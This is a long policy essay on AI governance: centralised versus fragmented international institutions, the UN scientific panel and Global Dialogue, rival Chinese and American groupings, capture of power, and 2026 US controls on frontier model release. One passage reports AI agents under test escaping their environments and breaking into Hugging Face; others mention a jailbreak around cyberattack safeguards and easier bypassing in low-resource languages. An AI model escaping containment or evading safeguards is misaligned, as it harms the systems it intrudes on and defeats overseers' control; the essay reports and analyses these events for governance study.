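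Opting out works well for people with alternatives. A parent who dislikes a school's AI tutor can ask for a human one or, with enough money, change schools. A benefit claimant may have the right to refuse automated processing, but if refusing means waiting 60 days for a decision instead of 20, and the rent is due in 30, that right is of little use. David Hume made a similar objection to Locke, doubting that a poor peasant who spoke no foreign language was free to leave the country. Distributed institutions have the same weakness, since the claimant cannot easily move to a province with a different system.

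The agency could give claimants a more genuine choice by offering a human decision just as quickly. If 5 per cent of 100,000 claimants chose it and each case took two hours, the agency would need about 10,000 hours of work a year, or roughly six full-time caseworkers, which seems affordable. No comparable arrangement exists for catastrophic misuse, because people cannot opt out of harms such as an epidemic. Decisions about shared risks therefore depend much more on authorisation.

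Authorisation can also fail the same claimant. Very few members of the Swiss assembly were unemployed, and most came from households with enough money. An assembly on benefit processing could recruit claimants directly and pay them for their time, but the other members could still outvote them. A claimant probably needs both a say in the rules and a right to human review that the majority cannot easily remove.

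Young children and future generations can neither vote nor opt out. Immanuel Kant's test for a law was whether everyone could have consented to it. Applied to a government's AI budget, this test would probably rule out spending the whole fund now and leaving the next generation to pay for the damage. The philosopher John Simmons objects that hypothetical agreement can show that a policy is morally justified but cannot give anyone the authority to impose it. But people not yet born cannot actually consent, so a government that took this objection as decisive would have no way to take their views into account.

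## Speed, participation and lock-in in international bodies

An international body that sought authorisation from everyone its decisions affect would need the agreement of nearly 200 governments. Getting it could take years, and they might agree only to something weak. Cihon and colleagues used the history of treaties to ask whether AI would still be better off with one central institution. Of the six considerations they weigh, political power and efficiency favour a central institution, while slowness and the difficulty of combining many members with strict rules count against it. Policy coordination and governments' freedom to choose among forums could favour either side, depending on the institution's design.

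### Political power

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the paper's main example of central power. Its members must treat one another equally, so a country that lowers a tariff for one member generally has to lower it for all. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. Cihon and colleagues count this "chilling effect" as a sign of the WTO's strength. It is also a warning, because trade came to take priority over environmental protection although no government had ranked the two. A powerful AI safety body might similarly lead health agencies to drop useful projects to avoid a dispute with it.

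Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, and rich countries promised in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to cut a group of gases that included them. The conflict lasted until 2016 (Cihon and colleagues give 2015), when governments agreed the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which they are still carrying out.

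The ozone negotiators fixed the problem themselves, so a central environmental authority wasn't essential, though one might have fixed it in less than 19 years. AI could produce similar conflicts between international bodies. One body might promote free sharing of AI models for biology because they speed up drug discovery, while another tries to restrict them because they could help someone design a virus.

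Central institutions may also owe their power to the countries behind them. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had American support, and may simply have expressed American power. In December 2019, the WTO's appeals body became unable to hear new appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. The WTO's formal structure had not changed, but a country that lost a case could now avoid a final ruling by appealing.

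### The cost of taking part

Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call treaty congestion, in which governments have more meetings to attend and reports to file than they can easily manage. Small countries and charities suffer most. Cihon and colleagues already saw signs of this in AI in 2020. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists a G7 summit in France, an American-led summit in Washington, three UN-linked meetings in Geneva and a Chinese conference in Shanghai, all within about five weeks in the summer of 2026. All three Geneva meetings were in session on 7 July, so a country with two AI specialists could not have sent one to each.

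Governments can make it easier to take part in many separate bodies without creating a central one. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled the first session alongside an existing summit in Geneva and encouraged donors to pay for people from developing countries to attend. Having many bodies also means that each needs its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce and well paid by companies. Sharing a venue does less to solve this problem.

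### Slow to build and hard to change

In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the Uruguay round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 per cent. The number of possible pairs of parties had grown from 171 to 7,750. But the agenda had also grown to include services and intellectual property, so the number of parties probably explains only part of the extra time.

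The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments had started work on an AI treaty when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and moved at the same pace, the treaty would take effect in late 2033.

Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over AI to be slow. Negotiations over new technology tend to take a long time when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments do, and both are true of AI. Small, informal groups of like-minded countries can often act sooner. While a large negotiation continues, leading companies and states can turn their own practices into the norm.

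A central institution can also be hard to change once it exists. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules and who takes part. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, although small charities, unlike powerful companies, cannot afford to send people to every forum in a distributed system. If a flagship AI institution failed publicly, governments might reject better proposals for years. An ineffective institution that survived could be just as harmful, because its existence would discourage governments from building another.

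Starting early can be better than waiting, even when there is a risk of lock-in. Suppose governments can set up a mediocre body now that produces benefits worth 60 a year, or spend two years designing one that produces 100. Over ten years, the mediocre body produces 600 if nobody can reform it, and waiting produces 800. But if governments can reform the mediocre body after two years so that it also produces 100 a year, starting now produces 920. Starting now is therefore better if the chance of successful reform is above about 63 per cent. Cihon and colleagues suggest raising that chance by renegotiating the terms regularly, adding new parts later, or including a sunset clause, which ends a mandate unless governments renew it.

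An early choice can also spread to other institutions. Governments used targets and timetables in a convention on air pollution, then in the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols, and most still frame their climate pledges that way. Later negotiators will probably copy the form of the first widely accepted AI commitments, whether or not it suits their subject.

### Many members or strict rules

Seeking wide membership can weaken an agreement's rules, as it did with the Paris Agreement of 2015. American negotiators expected the Senate to reject a treaty with strong obligations, so governments settled for one with few, in which each country makes its own pledge and the others review it. The United States could then join on the president's approval alone. It has since left, rejoined and left again, but the weaker rules still apply to the remaining members.

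For AI risks, which countries join a safety agreement matters more than how many do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. A safety agreement between those two countries alone would cover nine tenths of that capacity, while one among the UN's other 191 members would cover about a tenth. But an agreement between two countries would be a poor way to decide which benefits of AI to pursue, because about four in five people live elsewhere.

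Several narrow agreements can sometimes achieve more than a comprehensive one. Some scholars think an American-led climate partnership in Asia and the Pacific helped by securing voluntary commitments from countries that had no obligations under the Kyoto Protocol. Cihon and colleagues mention a similar proposal for military AI, with separate treaties on testing, liability and use. A powerful state that rejected limits on use might still sign the treaty on testing.

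### Choosing a forum

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution seems most likely to give the result one wants. When developing countries raised intellectual property at the UN's trade and development body, richer countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, where they got the result they wanted. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

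Weaker parties can also move negotiations to another forum. Campaigners and some governments, frustrated by slow talks on landmines in a UN arms-control forum, negotiated a ban separately in the Ottawa Treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. An early example in AI began in 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The move kept the proposal going but left most of the world out of the talks.

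The evidence on coordination is just as mixed. A central body reduces conflicts between mandates and gives governments an obvious place to talk. But separate organisations have also cut greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, often because the UN climate conference asked them to. Fragmented trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, but this took from 1947 to 1995, which is probably too slow for AI policy.

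### Conclusions and limits of the comparison

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how a central institution is designed. One that covered a coherent set of issues could do a lot of good, but locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. They also conclude that fragmentation will probably persist for the time being, so they recommend monitoring whether the separate bodies contradict one another, whether they work together, and whether they fill the gaps.

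The paper supports each consideration with only a few historical cases, which show that central institutions can be slow or powerful but not how often they are. Nobody can test whether the conflict over HFCs would have ended sooner if a central environmental agency had handled ozone policy. The paper also does not weight the six considerations, so having two in favour and two against does not mean the case is evenly balanced. Cihon and colleagues concede that the real obstacle may be rivalry between states, which a new structure would not remove.

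The treaty cases are also mostly about limits that governments place on each other, such as lower tariffs or emissions. Few resemble a choice between AI for tutoring and AI for diagnosis. The conclusion about design is hard to test because anyone can call a failed institution badly designed. The forecast of fragmentation is easier to check, and so far it has been right. Governments have created several new bodies since 2020, and none has authority over the others. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines.

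### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members.

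The panel must publish one report a year, which can be relevant to policy but cannot prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution excludes military AI and gives the panel no power to demand information from companies or governments. It provides no new money, so the panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

The United States objected even to this panel. The Inquirer quoted an American official, Lovelace, as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. That objection seems misplaced, since the panel has no authority. Lovelace also complained that the selection process lacked transparency. The UN says that three of its organisations reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

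The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026, five months after the panel's appointment. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. The panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, by the end of a two-year study, the systems could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when it began.

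The report also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The drawback is that a minister who accepts every finding still doesn't know what to fund first. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, warns that scientific bodies lose authority when they mismanage the balance between credibility and politics, a risk that may explain the panel's caution.

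The panel has responded quickly to new events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 21 September, the panel published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The brief says that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Two months is very fast compared with the treaty cases, but a small group can describe an incident much sooner than governments can agree on how to prevent another.

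Another brief, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, comes closer to advice about priorities. The summary, which a UN innovation network posted in November, reports that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that specialised tools for health and farming have already brought documented benefits. A minister with a small budget could reasonably take this as a reason to fund a crop-disease detection tool before a national language model.

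### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue is the political counterpart of the panel. Governments, companies, charities and researchers meet for up to two days a year to hear the panel's report and discuss subjects such as safety, human rights and access to computing. They take no binding decisions, and the two co-chairs write a summary. The Dialogue resembles the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which Cihon and colleagues describe as a place for discussion with no mandate even to consolidate principles.

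The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. People who send submissions to the UN are not a representative sample, and the ranking covered topics for discussion, not budgets. Even so, the ranking suggests that a central body would face disagreement about aims. A government whose hospitals have no diagnostic software may well worry less about advanced AI than a safety charity does.

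Governments also disagreed with one another. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares their statements and finds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, whereas a joint statement by China and a large group of developing countries did not mention human rights. It describes access to AI technology as the theme most likely to lead to commitments. The co-chairs acknowledged in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

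### Rival groups led by China and the United States

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an independent intergovernmental body that aims to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article mentions no power to inspect companies, fund projects or bind members.

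China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and says the organisation is outside the UN system. At its launch, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places on AI for developing countries over five years. If they all went to the other 37 countries that had joined by November, each would get about 27 places a year. That could help a small ministry a good deal but would make little difference in a country the size of Indonesia.

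Experts at a forum that Tanner and colleagues helped to run were sceptical of the organisation, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They described the launch as more an optics exercise than a clear commitment, and thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Their scepticism may be premature, because the organisation is only months old.

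The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, but the State Department plans to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each.

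Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese agreement in July. Cihon and colleagues found that powerful states benefit most from forum shopping, but a smaller state can evidently join rival groups rather than choose between them. Many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, so Kazakhstan may have good reason not to depend on one supplier.

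### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and India an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. Because each host chooses the theme, the series can take up new concerns quickly, but no permanent institution is responsible for ensuring that governments keep the promises they made at the previous summit. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration in Paris.

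The most lasting product of the summits is a series of scientific reports that governments requested at Bletchley. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in reviewing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. It appeared on 3 February 2026, in time to inform the New Delhi summit, according to PRNewswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

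Bengio therefore led two international assessments of AI in the same year, one for the summits and one for the UN. The two overlap, and a central institution would probably have paid for only one. But the UN report also covers subjects such as farming and children's rights, and its authors come from more countries. If either report lost its funding or credibility, governments would still have the other.

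### Whether the separate bodies coordinate

The results are uneven on the three tests that Cihon and colleagues proposed. There is some coordination. The experts at the forum saw different institutions converging on the same list of risks, including job losses and biological weapons, partly because the two scientific reports share that list. California and New York have worked together on how to define an AI incident. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, which would make the system polycentric.

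Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a Security Council briefing on 23 September, the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China has spent the past year building an international organisation. The two countries disagree about who should have authority at all, so better communication between secretariats won't resolve the conflict.

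Governments have begun to fill some of the gaps. That autumn, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, despite their disagreement at the UN. The deal resembles the climate cases, in which major powers accepted limited commitments that they would have rejected as part of a larger package. Military AI remains a large gap in the UN process because the panel and the Dialogue are not allowed to discuss it.

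### Participation since the 2024 count

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, about 60 per cent of the UN's members, took part in none. The second figure is more informative, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all seven.

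Attendance has clearly widened since then. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states in Geneva, while Tanner and colleagues count all 193 UN members. Even on the lower figure, only about 25 states were absent, so at least about 90 of the 118 must have attended. AI also came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, whereas five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

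Membership of initiatives outside the UN has probably grown more slowly. Of the Chinese-led organisation's 38 founding members, at least four (China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia) had already endorsed AI principles through the G20, one of the initiatives in the count. So the organisation can have brought in at most 34 of the 118 excluded countries, which would still leave 84. Other agreements since 2024 may have brought in more, but the advisory body has finished its work and has not repeated the count.

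Attending a meeting also gives a country only limited influence. A government can now say in Geneva which AI systems its people need, but the companies that build these systems are mostly American or Chinese, and nobody at the Dialogue can tell them what to build.

### Bodies that inform, convene or set priorities

The table shows which of the main bodies set outcome priorities and which only inform governments or bring them together.

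| Body | Who takes part | Output | Resources or powers | Role by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from 37 countries | Yearly report and briefs | No budget of its own | Informs |
| Global Dialogue | Nearly all UN members, companies and charities | Co-chairs' summary | No binding decisions | Convenes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding countries | Founding agreement | Training places promised by China | Convenes |
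| AI summits | Governments and companies | Declarations and a safety report | Voluntary commitments | Convene and inform |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Non-binding declaration | A small American fund | Sets a few priorities for supply chains |

Only Pax Silica clearly sets priorities, and the State Department decides how to spend the money. The UN advisory body proposed a global fund with a yearly list of investment areas, which would have gone further, but the General Assembly's resolution did not create one.

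The Dialogue may come closer in 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea for the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments could easily reach such understandings by naming both safety and capacity-building without deciding which comes first. The results will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue.

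At the same review, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. This works much like a sunset clause and reduces the risk of locking in a weak forum, but it also leaves little time. The panel's members serve until February 2029, while the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session.

The co-chairs might make more progress with specific projects that both build local expertise and improve safety, such as AI tests written with native speakers. The panel found that these tests let a country check how well a system works for its own population, and that people can bypass AI safety protections more easily in some languages with little data. The resolution already encourages UN agencies to take the Dialogue's work into account, so if governments agreed to prioritise these tests, an agency could start funding them without waiting for a treaty.

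## Concentrated power and capture

The UN's panel and Dialogue have so little power that nobody would gain much by controlling them. A national authority over budgets, computing power and the release of AI models would be well worth controlling, and the main argument against creating one starts from there. It runs:

1. Whoever sets priorities controls scarce money, computing power and permissions.
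2. A single body is a single target for lobbyists, or for anyone who wants to seize power.
3. AI lets rulers act with fewer willing officials and workers, which removes an old check on them.
4. Mistakes and abuses at the centre are therefore harder to reverse.

Therefore governments should divide this authority among several bodies.

### Money and permissions

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks when applied to money, because companies control most of it. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but the total of about $740 billion is roughly 2,500 times the $293 million that the Department of Energy offered to Genesis Mission research teams in March. If the department ranked its challenges badly, or to please a donor,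 the effect on the industry would be small.

The same figures support the best reply to the whole argument, which is that if no public authority sets priorities, the managers of a few companies will set most of them by default. These managers answer to customers and shareholders, so a bank with a large software budget will probably get what it needs before a benefits office does.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this private power could grow. Companies can sell AI worldwide from one place, and almost every industry could come to depend on it. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals relax the rules for AI companies, which then absorb much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics. Security agencies make these companies their partners, whereas in the past governments took over factories mainly during major wars. An AI company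 could then cripple a competitor or a country by refusing it access. Carvalho accepts that this depends on how hard the leading models are to catch up with, and considers competition policy a critical remedy.

Permissions are different because a government can stop a model with a letter, even if the company spent billions on it. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for the power to block or delay models, which is the power most prominent proposals would give to a central body.

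### One target or many

Capture means that an institution comes to serve an interest it was meant to govern. This can happen without bribery. An agency that relies on AI companies for technical advice, and hires most of its experts from them, may come to see problems as the companies do.

Dividing authority can make lobbying more unequal, as it does in international forums. Suppose a competent team to lobby one authority costs $500,000 a year. A software company with $10 million to spend and a patients' charity with $600,000 can both afford one. If ten provinces decide separately, the company can send a team to each for $5 million, while the charity can still afford only one team.

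Dividing a budget among several bodies makes it much less likely that most of it will be captured at once. If one body controls the whole budget and has a 10 per cent chance of capture, the expected loss is a tenth of the budget. If ten bodies share the budget equally and each independently has the same chance of capture, the total expected loss is unchanged, but the chance that captured bodies control more than half of the budget falls from 10 per cent to about one in 7,000. If the small bodies are twice as likely to be captured, the expected loss doubles, but the chance of losing more than half is only about 0.6 per cent.

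For tutoring contracts, the average loss from capture probably matters most, and one well-guarded authority might do better than ten separate bodies. The worst case matters more for the power to block AI models, because whoever captured that power could use it against rivals. Splitting it among ten bodies offers protection, but much of that protection disappears if one company persuades all ten with the same argument.

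Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* warns that community control of AI has no mechanism against capture by an organised minority. The people who attend sessions on how to design AI systems are usually activists, academics and professionals, not a random sample of those affected. The essay favours making AI companies satisfy many existing institutions instead. For example, a medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and an insurer can charge them more. A company that won over the licensing body would still have to satisfy the insurer. One reader replied that workers may call a technology unsafe because they fear for their jobs, so professional bodies need watching too. The essay concedes that a handful of companies would still build the most powerful models.

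### Governing with fewer people

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Suppose a minister secretly tells the benefits agency to reject claims from a district that votes for the opposition. If 500 caseworkers must take part, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the order, the chance that at least one exposes it is over 99 per cent. If an AI system decides the claims and only 20 supervisors know about the order, the chance is about 18 per cent.

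Carvalho thinks AI could also end a much broader kind of dependence. Throughout history, owners of capital have needed workers, and states have needed people to produce goods and fight wars. With human-level AI and humanoid robots, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income for the people AI displaced. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. It would require something close to transformative AI, and until then governments still have to bargain with the nurses, plumbers and soldiers they need.

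In the preparatory years, premise 3 therefore applies mostly to desk work. Even there, AI could replace the lost check with a different one. The benefits agency could record every instruction to its AI system, and an auditor could then find the minister's order in an afternoon. This works only if the minister cannot edit the records or choose the auditor.

The premise also applies to companies. A company that replaced most of its engineers with AI would have fewer employees who could expose misconduct, so letting companies set AI priorities does not avoid the problem.

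### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AI could endanger freedom by making the state either too strong or too weak. They build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the state and society are roughly in balance. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, and the "absent Leviathan", a state that cannot keep order, provide basic services or protect rights. Bullock and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Unlike transformative AI, it need not do physical work.

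AI could push a country towards despotism by making surveillance cheap. Software could watch every street camera continuously, whereas police now tend to check footage after somebody reports a crime. Governments could also enforce every rule to the letter, including rules that work tolerably only because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022, for example, the American road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Work inside government would move from many officials to one system. Bullock and colleagues think that very few people will make the decisions unless governments deliberately build in decentralised control.

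The state could become too weak if citizens, companies and criminals adopted AI faster than governments did. These groups could create financial structures too intricate for officials to follow, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any agency could monitor. The flood of AI-written appeals in German social courts is a mild version of this problem.

A country could leave the corridor on both sides at once. A benefits agency that cannot keep up with appeals might buy an AI system that monitors claimants closely, leaving them with worse service and less privacy. The account is hard to test, because nobody can measure how wide the corridor is or how near a country is to either edge. But it is a good reason to doubt that weakening the centre is always the cautious choice. Bullock and colleagues recommend tools that protect privacy, human oversight of AI decisions and local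 experiments, which a government could adopt with or without a central authority.

### One Western AI project or several

The most extreme form of centralisation would merge all Western AGI development into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, compares this with having several projects.

A merger would end races between Western companies, which may neglect safety to be first. But regulation could also slow these races, and competition has some safety benefits, since rivals examine one another's models and want to look responsible. Pooling computing power might lengthen America's lead over China and give it time to slow down at a dangerous stage, unless China merged its own projects in response. A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into, but they would try harder to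 steal its models.

A merger's effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would face no Western competitor skilled enough to expose malpractice or install checks against it, and no commercial pressure to sell its best models widely. It would also work more closely with the government. Rules could require it to share its models, but Forethought asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but considers the question very uncertain.

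That conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent, and thought regulators could not stop companies from racing, might reasonably accept more concentrated power. A later work-in-progress note published by Forethought tentatively favours an international project, which would not have to be controlled by one government alone.

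Rising training costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one, although some people think they make a merger inevitable. If a leading model costs $50 billion to develop and the market is worth $120 billion, two companies that split the market could both survive, each making a $10 billion profit. Forethought also suggests keeping several projects and requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. In 2026, the US government began, without public rules, to control the release of models but not their training.

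### American control of frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional abilities in cybersecurity, which attackers could use as well as defenders. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide, with the help of classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. The order stated that this part of it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

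Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department used export control law to tell Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

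On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and identified those partners to the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank calls the framework voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the framework as an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

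These events confirm premise 1 for permissions. They also show how a safety power can be used to set outcome priorities. The order directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Whoever chooses the trusted partners decides which organisations can look for flaws in their own systems first. For GPT-5.6, the chosen partners got at least a 12-day head start.

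The power looked open to abuse even without anyone capturing an agency. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and was fighting in court to label the company a supply chain risk. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes the concern that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as to promote safety. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who thought the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The public evidence does not settle whether officials acted from fear of attacks, hostility to the company or both.

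### The security case

The government had a plausible reason to act. According to the policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Commerce Department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people using a model for cyberattacks. If an attacker could use Fable 5 to break into hospital computers, the harm would not be limited to one state, so a national decision made sense. The decision also had to be quick, because consulting all 50 states first would have given attackers weeks to use the model.

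Even critics accept part of this case. The Center for American Progress says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

The size of the danger is less clear. The broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic said its own tests had found only a small number of known bugs. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt people who defend computer systems, since they lost the models too. Rasser blames the lack of any trusted, standard process for judging a model's risks or choosing a proportionate remedy. With such a process, officials might have given Anthropic 48 hours to fix the jailbreak, or asked it to suspend only the model's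 work on cybersecurity. The security case therefore supports a central power to stop a model quickly, but only if officials have to apply an agreed test before using it.

### Reversal and secrecy

The government reversed the shutdown within three weeks, and few legislatures correct a mistake so quickly. But the reversal is weak evidence against premise 4, because no court or vote in Congress forced it and it depended on the officials who had given the order. The wider practice also continued after the reversal, and OpenAI was still waiting for approval in July. A central body may find it easy to reverse one decision even when outsiders would find it very hard to take away its power to make such decisions.

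Competition between companies limited the damage. While Anthropic's two models were unavailable, its customers could use another company's, which they could not have done if the West had only one project. But competition did little to restrain the government. OpenAI restricted its own model when the government asked, without any public order.

Reversing a decision is harder still when nobody outside government knows the rules. Officials finished the framework by August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the identities of the trusted partners, the terms for companies that join a new cybersecurity clearinghouse, and the legal basis for both schemes. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt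 from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include the seven-page framework.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn from them which abilities worry the NSA most. It is much harder to justify keeping the scheme's legal basis and appeals process secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

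The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened. But as long as the list of partners is secret, a party that was refused access might never find out, and so could not challenge the decision.

### Safeguards

Separating functions would make abuse harder. One body could test models, another could decide whether to restrict them, and a third could hear appeals. The June order involves the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, but their heads all answer to the president, so the arrangement is still centralised. At a minimum, a department in a dispute with a company should have no say in whether that company may release a model.

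The government could publish the rules, the criteria for choosing partners and a short explanation of each restriction, while keeping the tests and the details of any jailbreak classified. Companies and voters could then compare cases and see, for example, whether officials had treated one company's model more leniently than a rival's similar one.

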